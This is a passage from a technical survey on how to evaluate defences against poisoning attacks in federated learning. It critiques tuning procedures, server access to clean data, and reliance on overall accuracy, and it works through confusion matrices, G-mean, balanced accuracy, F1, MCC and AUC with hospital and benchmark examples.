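Some settings work well against one attack and badly against another, but a server could choose the best setting for each attack only if it knew which attack was coming. The previous section's table of trimming counts shows how much this knowledge can reduce the error, measured as the distance from the honest average. In one case, two attackers send the value 10. In the other, nobody attacks, but two honest clients treat a rare disease.

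| Values trimmed from each end | Error with two attackers | Error with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best count for each case (4, then 0) | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0 in both cases | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 in both cases | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| 4 in both cases | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A paper that tuned the trimmed mean separately for each case would report errors of at most 0.05, even though no fixed trim count keeps both errors below 1.

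Tuning only on clean runs doesn't work, because without an attack the best setting is not to trim at all. It is better to tune each aggregator on a few development attacks, choose the setting whose worst result across them is best, freeze it, and then use different attacks for the final scores. The attacker may still adjust its strength to the frozen aggregator. This is reasonably fair, because the server has to pick its settings before training and an attacker can pick an attack afterwards.

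### What ByzFL and Blades hold equal

ByzFL, the library from González and colleagues, keeps all of an experiment's conditions in one file. The sample file specifies ten honest clients, one to four attackers, 800 training steps, three random seeds, a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and halves twice. These settings apply to both aggregators in the file, the median and the trimmed mean, and the server clips updates to length 2 before either aggregator receives them. The attackers join the ten honest clients instead of replacing some of them, so the amount of honest data stays the same as the poisoning fraction rises.

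This makes an experiment easy to repeat, but doesn't ensure fair tuning. González and colleagues give no search budget in their paper and no rule for choosing the learning rate or the clipping threshold, so users who want a fair search have to design one.

ByzFL's scoring also introduces some tuning for each attack. For every attack, it records the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A run that climbed to 90% by step 300 and then collapsed to 10% would count as 90%. A real server would need clean test data to know when to stop, and the best moment may differ from attack to attack. This scoring inflates the results of unstable aggregators most, so it would help to report the final accuracy as well.

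Blades is a 2024 benchmark suite by Li, Ngai, Voigt and others. González and colleagues say its code repeats the experiments in the Blades paper but is hard for others to build on. Their own library competes with Blades, so this may be a little harsh. Rerunning a fixed set of experiments guarantees the same conditions each time, but it also repeats any learning rate that happens to suit one aggregator.

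With shared code, more people may also notice mistakes. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for one backdoor attack miscalculated a distance used by a defence called DeepSight. The error made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, so the attack looked more effective than it was. A mistake in a shared library would affect every paper that used it, but in the same way.

### What the server is given

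Aggregators also differ in what the server has to know, such as the number of attackers. Dao and colleagues tested a version of Multi-Krum that was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round and removed that many. In one backdoor test, it removed 83% of the malicious updates. Because it removed as many updates as there were malicious ones, 83% of the updates it removed were also malicious. For the other detectors, at most 40% of the removed updates were malicious.

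Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best-performing detector, but Multi-Krum is given the number of clients to remove, while a detector such as FLDetector has to determine it. The result shows how well Multi-Krum can rank updates when that number is known, but doesn't show how well it would detect attackers without it.

The trimmed mean uses only updates from the current round, but FLDetector also needs updates from several earlier rounds, and FedRecover needs them from all earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store these updates in one MNIST experiment. They consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device training, where a client takes part in too few rounds to build up a history. An experiment in which all clients join every round therefore gives these two defences information that they would lack on a network of phones.

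The largest difference between aggregators is that some have a clean dataset on the server. FLTrust, a defence from 2021, has the server train on a small trusted dataset and compare each client's update with its own. The weight of a client's update is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight of 0.8, and one that sends (−1, 0) gets a weight of zero. Li and colleagues point out that defences of this type may work even when more than half of the updates are malicious, which is more than the median can tolerate.

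Fang and colleagues object to keeping clean data on the server because a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, and because holding clean data may violate privacy. Dao and colleagues exclude clean server data from their benchmark because of privacy. The privacy objection seems too broad, since a hospital network could use public images or records from patients who had agreed to it. The objection about distribution is stronger, because a trusted dataset with no cases of a rare disease could lead the server to give little weight to the one hospital that treats it.

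Putting aggregators that use clean data in the same table as those that don't can help an operator decide whether to collect a few hundred clean examples. But if FLTrust beats the median in that table, the reason may be the clean data rather than the aggregation rule. With the same examples, a server could run the median, the trimmed mean and Krum side by side, test the three resulting models in each round and keep the best one. It could also ignore the clients and train on the clean data alone.

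Both should be in the table as baselines, in a separate group for rules that use clean data. Researchers should also vary the size of the clean dataset and test one that is missing a class. If FLTrust can't beat a simple use of the same data, its lead over the ordinary median is little evidence that its formula helps.

### Do we need new aggregation rules?

Fang and colleagues argue that new aggregation rules aren't needed. In their method, FoundationFL (see the section on coordinated attacks), the server adds copies of one client's update and then applies the ordinary trimmed mean or median. To choose the client, the server builds two extreme vectors, one from the largest value in each coordinate and one from the smallest. It picks the client whose update is farthest from the nearer of the two. By default, the server adds half as many copies as there are clients.

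The table gives the percentage of test examples misclassified under Stat-Opt when 20% of clients are malicious. HAR contains phone-sensor data on people's movements, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | Trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 47 | 35 | 19 |
| HAR | 26 | 16 | 8 |
| Purchase | 47 | 48 | 21 |

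The trimmed mean dropped as many values from each end as there were attackers. More trimming probably would not have closed its gap with FoundationFL, because the median, which is the trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible, did far worse than FoundationFL on all four datasets. A different learning rate might still narrow the gap. Without an attack, FoundationFL's error matched the plain mean's on every dataset, so the copies seem to do little harm in that case.

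But these results don't show that the existing rules are enough, because a comparison should treat FoundationFL as a new aggregator, even though its last step is an existing one. With 100 clients, FoundationFL adds 50 copies and trims 20 values from each end, which leaves 110. If the trimming removes none of the copies, 51 of those 110 values come from a single client. The ordinary trimmed mean never gives one client that much influence. FoundationFL should therefore get the same tuning budget as any other aggregator and be tested against the same tailored attacks.

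Fang and colleagues prove that training converges for a slightly different method from the one they tested. The proof assumes that the server makes the added updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the kind of server data they call impractical in other defences. They say this assumption is only for the theory, and the method they tested copies a client's update instead.

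## Why overall accuracy can mislead

Most of the results so far are overall accuracies, the share of all test examples that a model classifies correctly. This score counts every example equally, so a class with few examples has little effect on it. An attack can make the model useless for such a class and barely change its overall accuracy.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts test results by true class and predicted class. Suppose some hospitals train a model to detect a disease and test it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. After a clean run, the counts are:

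| | Classified as ill | Classified as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Healthy (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients classified as ill, 80 out of 100 or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients classified as healthy, 855 out of 900 or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, 935 out of 1,000 or 93.5%.

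If p is the share of positives in the test set, the true positives make up p · sensitivity of all patients and the true negatives make up (1 − p) · specificity. Therefore

accuracy = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · specificity.

With any number of classes, accuracy is the sum of each class's recall times its share of the test set. If 10% of patients are ill and a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, its accuracy is 0.1 · 0.80 + 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.935. If sensitivity fell to zero and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would drop by 8 percentage points. With only 1% of patients ill, it would drop by 0.8 points, which could easily be mistaken for the difference between two random seeds.

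*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) tested a label-flipping attack on an ordinary, non-federated model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If the clean model had recognised every truck, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already missed many trucks, or accuracy on other classes improved. It is hard to tell which, because Dahme ran each setting only three times, on one small model.

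### Three aggregators on the same patients

Now suppose an attacker poisons the training, and the hospitals compare three aggregators on the same 1,000 patients:

| Model | Ill patients found (of 100) | Healthy patients cleared (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 80 | 855 | 93.5% |
| Aggregator A, attacked | 0 | 900 | 90.0% |
| Aggregator B, attacked | 75 | 792 | 86.7% |
| Aggregator C, attacked | 40 | 891 | 93.1% |

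C has the highest accuracy, followed by A and then B. But A's model is useless to the hospitals because it classifies everyone as healthy. C's model finds half as many ill patients as the clean model, but its accuracy is only 0.4 points lower because it also raises 36 fewer false alarms. B's model finds nearly as many ill patients as the clean model, but it comes last because it raises 63 more false alarms.

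The ranking also depends on how many ill patients are in the test set. The next table keeps every model's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only that share:

| Share of ill patients | Clean run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.25% | 95.00% | 87.35% | 96.05% |
| 10% | 93.50% | 90.00% | 86.70% | 93.10% |
| 50% | 87.50% | 50.00% | 81.50% | 69.50% |

When 5% of the patients are ill, A and C both have higher overall accuracy than the clean run, as though the attack had improved the model. B is more accurate than C only once about 24% of the patients are ill. On G-mean and balanced accuracy, which the next section covers, B ranks first regardless of how many patients are ill.

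### An imbalanced CIFAR-10 test

Khan and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean and the Stat-Opt attack. They trained AlexNet with 100 clients, first on the standard dataset, whose ten classes are equal in size, and then on a version from which they had removed 90% of the examples in every class except class 0. These are the results in per cent:

| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
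|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, overall accuracy | 70.82 | 42.66 |
| Balanced data, class 0 | 75.8 | 17.3 |
| Imbalanced data, overall accuracy | 68 | 48 |
| Imbalanced data, class 0 | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| Imbalanced data, mean per-class accuracy | 52 | 27 |

Under attack, the model had higher overall accuracy on the imbalanced data (48%) than on the balanced data (42.66%). Much of that 48% came from class 0, and accuracy averaged over classes was only 27% on the imbalanced data, compared with 42.66% on the balanced data, where the two measures are equal.

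The test set must also have been imbalanced, because otherwise overall and mean per-class accuracy would be equal. If it had the training set's ten-to-one ratio, class 0 made up 10/19 of it. An attack that made the model put every image in class 0 would then have left it with an overall accuracy of 52.6%, almost 5 points above the 48%.

The 27% doesn't follow from the other figures. Without an attack, they fit together. A mean of 52% with class 0 at 86.2% leaves an average of 48.2% for the other nine classes, and weighting class 0 ten times as heavily as each of the others gives an overall accuracy of

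(10 · 86.2 + 9 · 48.2)/19 = 68.2%.

Under attack, overall accuracy is 48% and class 0 accuracy is 64.3%, which implies an average of 29.9% for the other nine classes. The mean over all ten would then be about 33%, and rounding in the 48% could change this by at most one point. The 27% may come from leaving class 0 out of the sum but still dividing by ten, since the nine smaller classes' accuracies add up to 269, which would give 26.9%. The match may also be a coincidence.

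Either figure is far below the overall accuracy of 48%, so Khan and colleagues are right that overall accuracy overstates this model's performance. But the discrepancy affects whether the attack appears more harmful on imbalanced data. The attack removed 40% of the model's mean per-class accuracy on balanced data. On imbalanced data, it removed 48% if the mean fell to 27%, but 36% if it fell to 33%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, because removing examples shrank the training set from 50,000 images to 9,500.

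### Test error and the class under attack

Some papers report test error, which can have the same weakness. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) includes a label-flip attack on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 75% of the people in it earn $50,000 or less. A fifth of the clients were malicious and relabelled all their high earners as low earners.

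Under the plain mean, the share of high earners that the model recognised fell from 39.06% to 10.98%, while test error rose only from 0.350 to 0.374. Test error here is the loss that training minimises, not the share of wrong answers. Because the loss is averaged over all test examples, low earners dominate it too.

Jebreel and colleagues don't report overall accuracy under this attack, but the accuracy formula gives a range. Their clean model scored 82.56%, which implies that it classified about 96.9% of low earners correctly. If the attack didn't lower that figure, accuracy afterwards was between 75.6% and 77.9%, a drop of roughly 5 to 7 points that would have given some warning. However, classifying everyone as a low earner scores 75.2%, so the attacked model was barely more accurate. Despite its 82.56% accuracy, even the clean model missed six out of ten high earners.

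Test error can even reverse the ranking of aggregators. On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues had the malicious clients relabel cats as dogs. Without an attack, the plain mean had a test error of 0.881 and recognised 70.73% of cats. Under attack, the results were:

| Aggregator | Test error | Cats recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.896 | 42.60% |
| Mean | 0.913 | 53.82% |
| Median | 0.943 | 58.01% |
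| Trimmed mean | 0.943 | 58.43% |
| FoolsGold | 0.989 | 67.41% |

Apart from the tie between the median and the trimmed mean, the aggregator with the lower test error always recognised fewer cats. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, which was effective against attackers who all relabelled the same class. Jebreel and colleagues attribute its high test error to the honest contributions it also gave less weight to. Multi-Krum had the lowest test error under attack, but it removed some honest clients and kept some attackers. A paper that reported only test error would therefore have recommended Multi-Krum, which did worst on cats, the class under attack.

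### One class out of seventeen

When there are many classes, overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one of them, even if they are all the same size, because each is a small share of the test set. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort electrical signals into 17 classes of equal size, one of which was normal. Ten clients took part, each representing the operator of a small local grid.

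The attack targeted a fault that combines a voltage dip with a distorted waveform and can overheat transformers. A malicious client relabelled this fault as normal, trained on the relabelled data, and scaled up its update so that taking the plain mean of all updates would replace the shared model with the attacker's. With one malicious client out of ten, accuracy on the fault fell from about 96% to nearly 0%, while the other classes were largely unaffected.

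Alsabaan and colleagues give no overall accuracy for this attack, but losing the class could lower it by at most 96/17, or about 5.6 points, from 96.05% to about 90.4%. In a separate untargeted attack, four of the ten clients gave their examples random labels, and overall accuracy fell to 89.9%. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could hardly distinguish a model that had become somewhat worse in general from one that never detected a dangerous fault.

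Papers often define accuracy as true positives plus true negatives, divided by all examples, which can inflate the score when there are many classes. To apply this formula to 17 classes, a researcher might treat each class in turn as positive and the other 16 as negative, then average the results. A model that put every signal in the same class would score 88.9%, because for 16 of the 17 classes it gets every negative right. Only 1/17 of its answers, or 5.88%, would be correct. Alsabaan and colleagues report exactly 5.88% after their strongest attack, so they evidently measured the share of correct answers.

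### When accuracy is enough

Overall accuracy is adequate if the classes are balanced, an untargeted attack damages all of them about equally, and all errors are equally serious. With balanced classes, it equals the average recall across classes. When the damage is evenly spread, a drop in overall accuracy also shows roughly how much each class lost. If all errors are equally serious and the test set has the same mix of classes as real use, accuracy measures what the operator cares about.

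*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a 2022 paper on antibody tests, defends accuracy as the baseline goal because patients care most about getting a correct result. Sensitivity and specificity don't account for how common a disease is, so a test with excellent sensitivity can still be wrong half the time if the disease is rare. This is a good argument when a missed case and a false alarm are about equally bad. In the hospital example, B finds 35 more ill patients than C but raises 99 more false alarms, so B is the better choice only if missing a patient is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. It seems likely to be that much worse in cancer screening. If the positives were spam emails and each false alarm a lost legitimate email, C might be the best of the three.

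Overall accuracy can hide a failure on one class even when the test set is balanced. Suppose a model reads digits, each digit makes up a tenth of the test set, and the clean model recognises 90% of each. An attack that leaves the model unable to recognise any 7s lowers its accuracy to 81%, and so does an attack that lowers the recall of every digit to 81%. On random postcodes, the two attacked models would make mistakes on about the same number, but the first would misread every postcode containing a 7.

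Targeted attacks on balanced data can cause a large loss in one class but a much smaller loss in overall accuracy. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), label flipping by 40% of clients reduced the recall of one CIFAR-10 class to 0%. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, that loss alone can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an attack that relabels circles as donuts, tested on about 5,000 images, of which 500 were circles. In one run, the model classified 12.6% of the circles as donuts, but those 63 errors lowered overall accuracy by only 1.3 points, and it was still 96.48%.

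An untargeted attack can also harm some classes more than others. In Khan and colleagues' balanced test, Stat-Opt lowered overall accuracy by 28 points but accuracy on class 0 by 58.5 points. A paper can't justify omitting per-class results by saying the damage is even, because only those results can confirm that.

High accuracy does limit how badly a class can have suffered. If every error fell on one class, its recall would be

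1 − (share of all examples misclassified)/(class's share of the test set),

so its true recall can't be lower than that. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.73% to 98.11% when 30% of clients relabelled 6s as 0s. The model therefore misclassified 1.89% of all images. As 6s are about a tenth of the test set, it must still have recognised roughly 80% of them. Accuracy alone rules out a collapse here, but not the loss of almost a fifth of the class. For the hospital's 100 ill patients, an accuracy of 93.1% guarantees a sensitivity of only 31%, and 90% guarantees nothing.

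Overall accuracy averages over clients as well as classes, so it can also hide how unevenly an attack affects them. In Khan and colleagues' test of the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most writers ended up below 66%.

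## Sensitivity, specificity and G-mean

Only ill patients count towards sensitivity and only healthy ones towards specificity, so an attack's effect on a small class isn't masked by results on a large one. Both rates also stay the same when the test set contains more or fewer ill patients, as long as those patients are similar. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wearable devices that jointly train a health-tracking model, which should be especially sensitive to abnormal heart rates even though most of its readings are normal.

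### Which damage lowers which rate

An attacker can lower sensitivity by relabelling ill patients as healthy, so that the model misses more of them. An aggregator can also lower it without an attacker if it discards the updates of the only hospital that treats the disease.

Malicious clients can lower specificity by relabelling healthy patients as ill, which makes the model raise more false alarms. Someone attacking a network intrusion detector might want this, since analysts who get hundreds of false alarms a day may stop checking them. An untargeted attack can lower both sensitivity and specificity, or push every prediction into one class, which takes one of the two rates to 0 and the other to 1.

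Either rate alone is easy to maximise. A model that classifies everyone as ill has a sensitivity of 1. If a model ignores the patients' data and classifies a random share q of them as ill, its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q, so the two add up to 1. In the hospital example, the sum is also 1 for aggregator A, but 1.39 for C and 1.63 for B.

### The geometric mean of the two rates

Kubat and Matwin proposed combining the two rates in *Addressing the Curse of Imbalanced Training Sets* (1997), a paper about training classifiers on data with far more negatives than positives. Their measure, now usually called G-mean, is

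G-mean = √(sensitivity · specificity).

These are the values for the three aggregators and the clean run:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.80 | 0.95 | 93.5% | 0.87 |
| Aggregator A, attacked | 0.00 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 0.00 |
| Aggregator B, attacked | 0.75 | 0.88 | 86.7% | 0.81 |
| Aggregator C, attacked | 0.40 | 0.99 | 93.1% | 0.63 |

B moves from last place on accuracy to first, and A, which finds no ill patients, drops to zero.

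Because G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, it responds to relative changes in them. Halving sensitivity multiplies G-mean by √0.5, or about 0.71, whether sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.10 to 0.05. Specificity would have to double to offset this, which is impossible if it is already above 0.5, so a model that neglects one class can't recover its G-mean by doing better on the other.

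G-mean also gives a minimum for sensitivity and specificity. Neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least the square of G-mean. B's G-mean of 0.81 means that both are at least 0.66, but its accuracy of 86.7% gives no minimum for the proportion of ill patients it classifies correctly.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates, (sensitivity + specificity)/2. The two measures are linked by

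G-mean² = balanced accuracy² − (half the gap between the rates)².

G-mean is therefore balanced accuracy with a penalty for the gap between sensitivity and specificity. The penalty is tiny when the two rates are close, as in the clean run, where balanced accuracy is 0.875 and G-mean is 0.872.

Balanced accuracy and G-mean can rank models differently when the gap between sensitivity and specificity is large. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 1, while another has 0.72 for both. The first model has the higher balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.72), but the second has the higher G-mean (0.72 against 0.71).

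A clear advantage of balanced accuracy is that every model that ignores its input scores 0.5 on average. The G-mean of such a model can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often it predicts illness. A G-mean of 0.5 could therefore come from tossing a coin or from a useful model that finds a quarter of the ill patients with no false alarms.

### F1 and Matthews correlation

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which in terms of counts is

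F1 = 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Zhang and colleagues introduce F1 among their measures of overall performance, but true negatives (TN) don't appear in the formula. Suppose the hospitals added 9,000 obviously healthy patients to the test set and B cleared them all. B's F1 would stay the same, while its specificity would rise from 0.88 to 0.99 and its G-mean from 0.81 to 0.86. This matters for network traffic, where researchers can add almost any amount of harmless data to a test set.

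The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is the correlation between the true and predicted classes, so it is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. For A the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

| Measure | Clean run | A | B | C |
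|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-mean | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.695 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MCC | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

C scores slightly higher than B on both F1 and MCC because both measures penalize false alarms, and 108 of B's 183 alarms are false, compared with nine of C's 49. This order depends on how common the disease is. If half of the patients were ill and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, B would lead C by 0.80 to 0.57 on F1 and by 0.64 to 0.48 on MCC. So F1 values from two papers aren't comparable unless their test sets contain a similar share of positives.

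### AUC and a poisoned threshold

Most classifiers first give each patient a score between 0 and 1, then classify everyone above a threshold, often 0.5, as ill. The measures above depend on that threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, doesn't. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

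AUC = (pairs in which the ill patient scores higher + ½ · tied pairs)/(all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient).

Suppose that after an attack, a model gives three ill patients scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three healthy patients scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies nobody as ill, so its sensitivity and G-mean are 0.

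A label flip in one direction can produce this pattern. Suppose malicious clients relabel a random fraction b of all ill patients as healthy, and the model learns exactly how often each kind of patient is labelled "ill". A patient whose true probability of illness is p then gets a score of (1 − b)·p. All scores shrink by the same factor, so their order and the AUC don't change. But at b = 0.4, a patient needs a true probability above 0.83 to pass the threshold of 0.5, and when b exceeds 0.5, no patient can pass it.

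If the hospitals have some trustworthy labelled cases, they can undo the attack's damage by lowering the threshold (to 0.3 when b = 0.4). Otherwise, they probably wouldn't know where to set it, and the model they deploy would miss many of the ill patients. An experimenter who picks the best threshold on the test set after each attack uses labels that the server would lack in practice, so the resulting G-mean is too high.

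A fairer procedure is to fix the threshold before the attack and report both AUC and the G-mean at that threshold. If G-mean falls sharply while AUC stays high, the model still distinguishes the classes but its threshold is wrong. If both fall, the model has lost some of its ability to distinguish them.

### G-mean with many classes

With K classes, G-mean is the K-th root of the product of all K recalls. A single recall of zero makes the score zero, so a model that misses every sample of one class scores the same as a model that does so for nearly all classes. In the Raspberry Pi experiment by Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, Krum's model recognised only two of the four device types. Its G-mean would have been zero, or close to it, in all twelve scenarios, although its accuracy was 0.6896.

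Close to zero, the score depends heavily on very few examples. Take a model with 17 equal classes, like the electrical-fault classifier in the previous section, and suppose that it has a recall of 0.96 on 16 of them. This is how the last class affects the score:

| Recall on the last class | G-mean | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
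| 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

If the test set has 100 examples of that class, recognising one of them instead of none raises G-mean from 0 to 0.73. Recognising 47 more raises it by only another 0.19. Imbalanced-learn, a Python library, lets users replace a recall of zero with a small constant. This keeps G-mean above zero, but the score then depends heavily on the constant. A constant of 0.01 would give 0.73 here, and 0.001 would give 0.64.

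The table also shows that G-mean is not very sensitive to a large drop in one class's recall if that recall stays above zero. Halving one recall out of 17 lowers G-mean by only 0.04. G-mean also guarantees less about the worst class as the number of classes grows, because with K classes the lowest recall can be as small as G-mean to the power of K. A G-mean of 0.9 guarantees that every recall is at least 0.81 with two classes, but only 0.35 with ten. A study with many classes should therefore report the lowest recall, or the recall of the class under attack, next to any average.

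### Melanomas in a federation of 15 clients

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) shows why per-class results are needed. FedGT is a defence for servers that see only the combined updates of groups of clients. It puts each client into several overlapping groups, tests each group's combined model, and uses the pattern of failed tests to work out which clients are probably malicious. One version estimates how many clients are malicious and removes that many, while the other removes every client whose level of suspicion is above a threshold.

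Fifteen clients held skin images from ISIC2019, a dataset with eight classes. The malicious ones relabelled melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, as moles. These are the averages over three runs with five malicious clients:

| Defence | Melanomas classified as moles | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal of malicious clients | 20.01% | 61.01% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 22.66% | 61.41% |
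| FedGT, suspicion threshold | 17.69% | 54.90% |
| Geometric median | 38.47% | 61.73% |
| Plain mean | 38.70% | 60.30% |

The geometric median has the highest balanced accuracy, but its model misclassifies melanomas as moles nearly twice as often as a model trained without the malicious clients. It makes this error only slightly less often than the plain mean's model. Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem because it averages the recalls of eight classes. An 18-point drop in one recall lowers the average by only about 2 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that.

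G-mean wouldn't have done much to reveal this attack. The figures imply that melanoma recall is at most 80.0% with perfect removal and at most 61.5% with the geometric median. If it fell from 80.0% to 61.5% and recall for the other classes stayed the same, the eight-class G-mean would fall by about 3%. The share of melanomas classified as moles does reveal the attack, and Xhemrishi and colleagues sensibly make it their main measure.

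Balanced accuracy measures the damage from an attack much better when that damage is spread over all classes. In a second experiment, malicious clients shifted every label to the next class. With five malicious clients, balanced accuracy fell from 61.88% to 42.64% under the plain mean, but was 52.34% under the geometric median.

### How often studies report G-mean

G-mean seems uncommon in comparisons of robust aggregators. Li and colleagues and González and colleagues rank aggregators by accuracy, Xhemrishi and colleagues use balanced accuracy on their medical images, and F1 is a common metric for the detection of malicious clients. These few papers are weak evidence of exactly how rare G-mean is, but a researcher who uses it will probably find few published values to compare against.

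G-mean can sometimes be calculated from other reported results. In the census experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, a label flip cut the recall of high earners from 39.06% to 10.98%. G-mean was about 0.62 before the attack. If the recall of low earners stayed at about 96.9%, G-mean fell by almost half, to about 0.33. Balanced accuracy would have fallen from 0.68 to about 0.54, which is arguably just as clear a warning, because a model that ignores its input scores 0.5.

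Authors could save readers this arithmetic by publishing the confusion matrix for every aggregator and attack. All the threshold-based measures in this section can be calculated from it, and it has only four entries when there are two classes.

### A hospital with five ill patients

Sensitivity is noisy when few patients are ill. If a hospital's test set has five ill patients, each one detected adds 0.2 to sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.95, detecting three, four or all five gives a G-mean of 0.75, 0.87 or 0.97.

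A model that finds 80% of ill patients in the long run will find all five in a group of five about 33% of the time, and three or fewer about 26% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) is 28% to 99% for four out of five, and 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100. If the hospital compares two aggregators with true sensitivities of 80% and 60%, testing each on a different group of five ill patients, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time.

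Combining patients from several hospitals reduces this noise, but the result depends on whether researchers average the hospitals' G-means or add up the counts first. Suppose two hospitals have five ill patients each, and the model finds all of them at the first hospital and none at the second, with no false alarms at either. The average of the two G-means is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the researchers add up the counts first, sensitivity is 0.5 and G-mean is 0.71. The G-mean from the combined counts is generally less noisy, but it hides that the model missed every ill patient at one hospital.

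Zhang and colleagues point out that a client may hold no examples of some class. Sensitivity at a hospital without ill patients is 0/0, so researchers who average over hospitals have to say whether they leave such hospitals out. Counting the undefined value as zero would lower an aggregator's average, and counting it as one would raise it, even though the aggregator can't affect whether a hospital has ill patients.

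### What a good G-mean can hide

Two models with the same G-mean can make very different mistakes. Suppose one has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and another has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Both have a G-mean of 0.73 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, the first model misses 10 ill patients and raises 360 false alarms, while the second misses 40 and raises 90. The first is better only if missing an ill patient is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. G-mean can't show which model is better, because it treats the two rates symmetrically and doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is.

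It also leaves out how often an alarm is right. If p is the share of people who are ill,

precision = p·sensitivity/(p·sensitivity + (1 − p)·(1 − specificity)).

With the clean run's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, a model applied to 10,000 people, 1% of them ill, would flag 80 of the 100 ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 14% of the 575 people flagged would be ill, compared with 64% when 10% were ill, yet G-mean is 0.87 in both cases.

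For a rare disease, this can change which aggregator is preferable. At 1% prevalence, B's model would find 75 ill people and raise 1,188 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms would be right. C's model would find 40 and raise 99 false alarms, so 29% of its alarms would be right. If each alarm leads to a cheap blood test, B still looks better. If it leads to surgery, or to an analyst spending an hour on a suspected intrusion, C might be better. An operator who can estimate the cost of each kind of error should compare total costs. G-mean is more useful when no such estimate exists.

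A backdoor may not change sensitivity, specificity or G-mean, because an ordinary test set contains no inputs with the trigger. Studies of backdoors therefore need a separate score for such inputs.

### Detecting malicious clients is a different test

Some papers report sensitivity, often called recall, for how well a defence detects malicious clients, so the positives are malicious clients rather than ill patients. High sensitivity in this sense means that the server detected most attackers. It doesn't measure how many ill patients the final model would identify.

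Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, report both kinds of result. Their aggregator, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client while it trains the model, and they count a client as flagged if its weight is 0.0001 or less. In one MNIST experiment, 20 of 200 clients were malicious. The attack combined reversed gradients with randomly altered copies of the shared model. FedLAW's detection had a precision of 0.696, a recall of 0.707, an F1 of 0.701 and an accuracy of 0.940, averaged over five runs. Rounded to whole clients, this corresponds to:

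| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (20) | 14 | 6 |
| Honest (180) | 6 | 174 |

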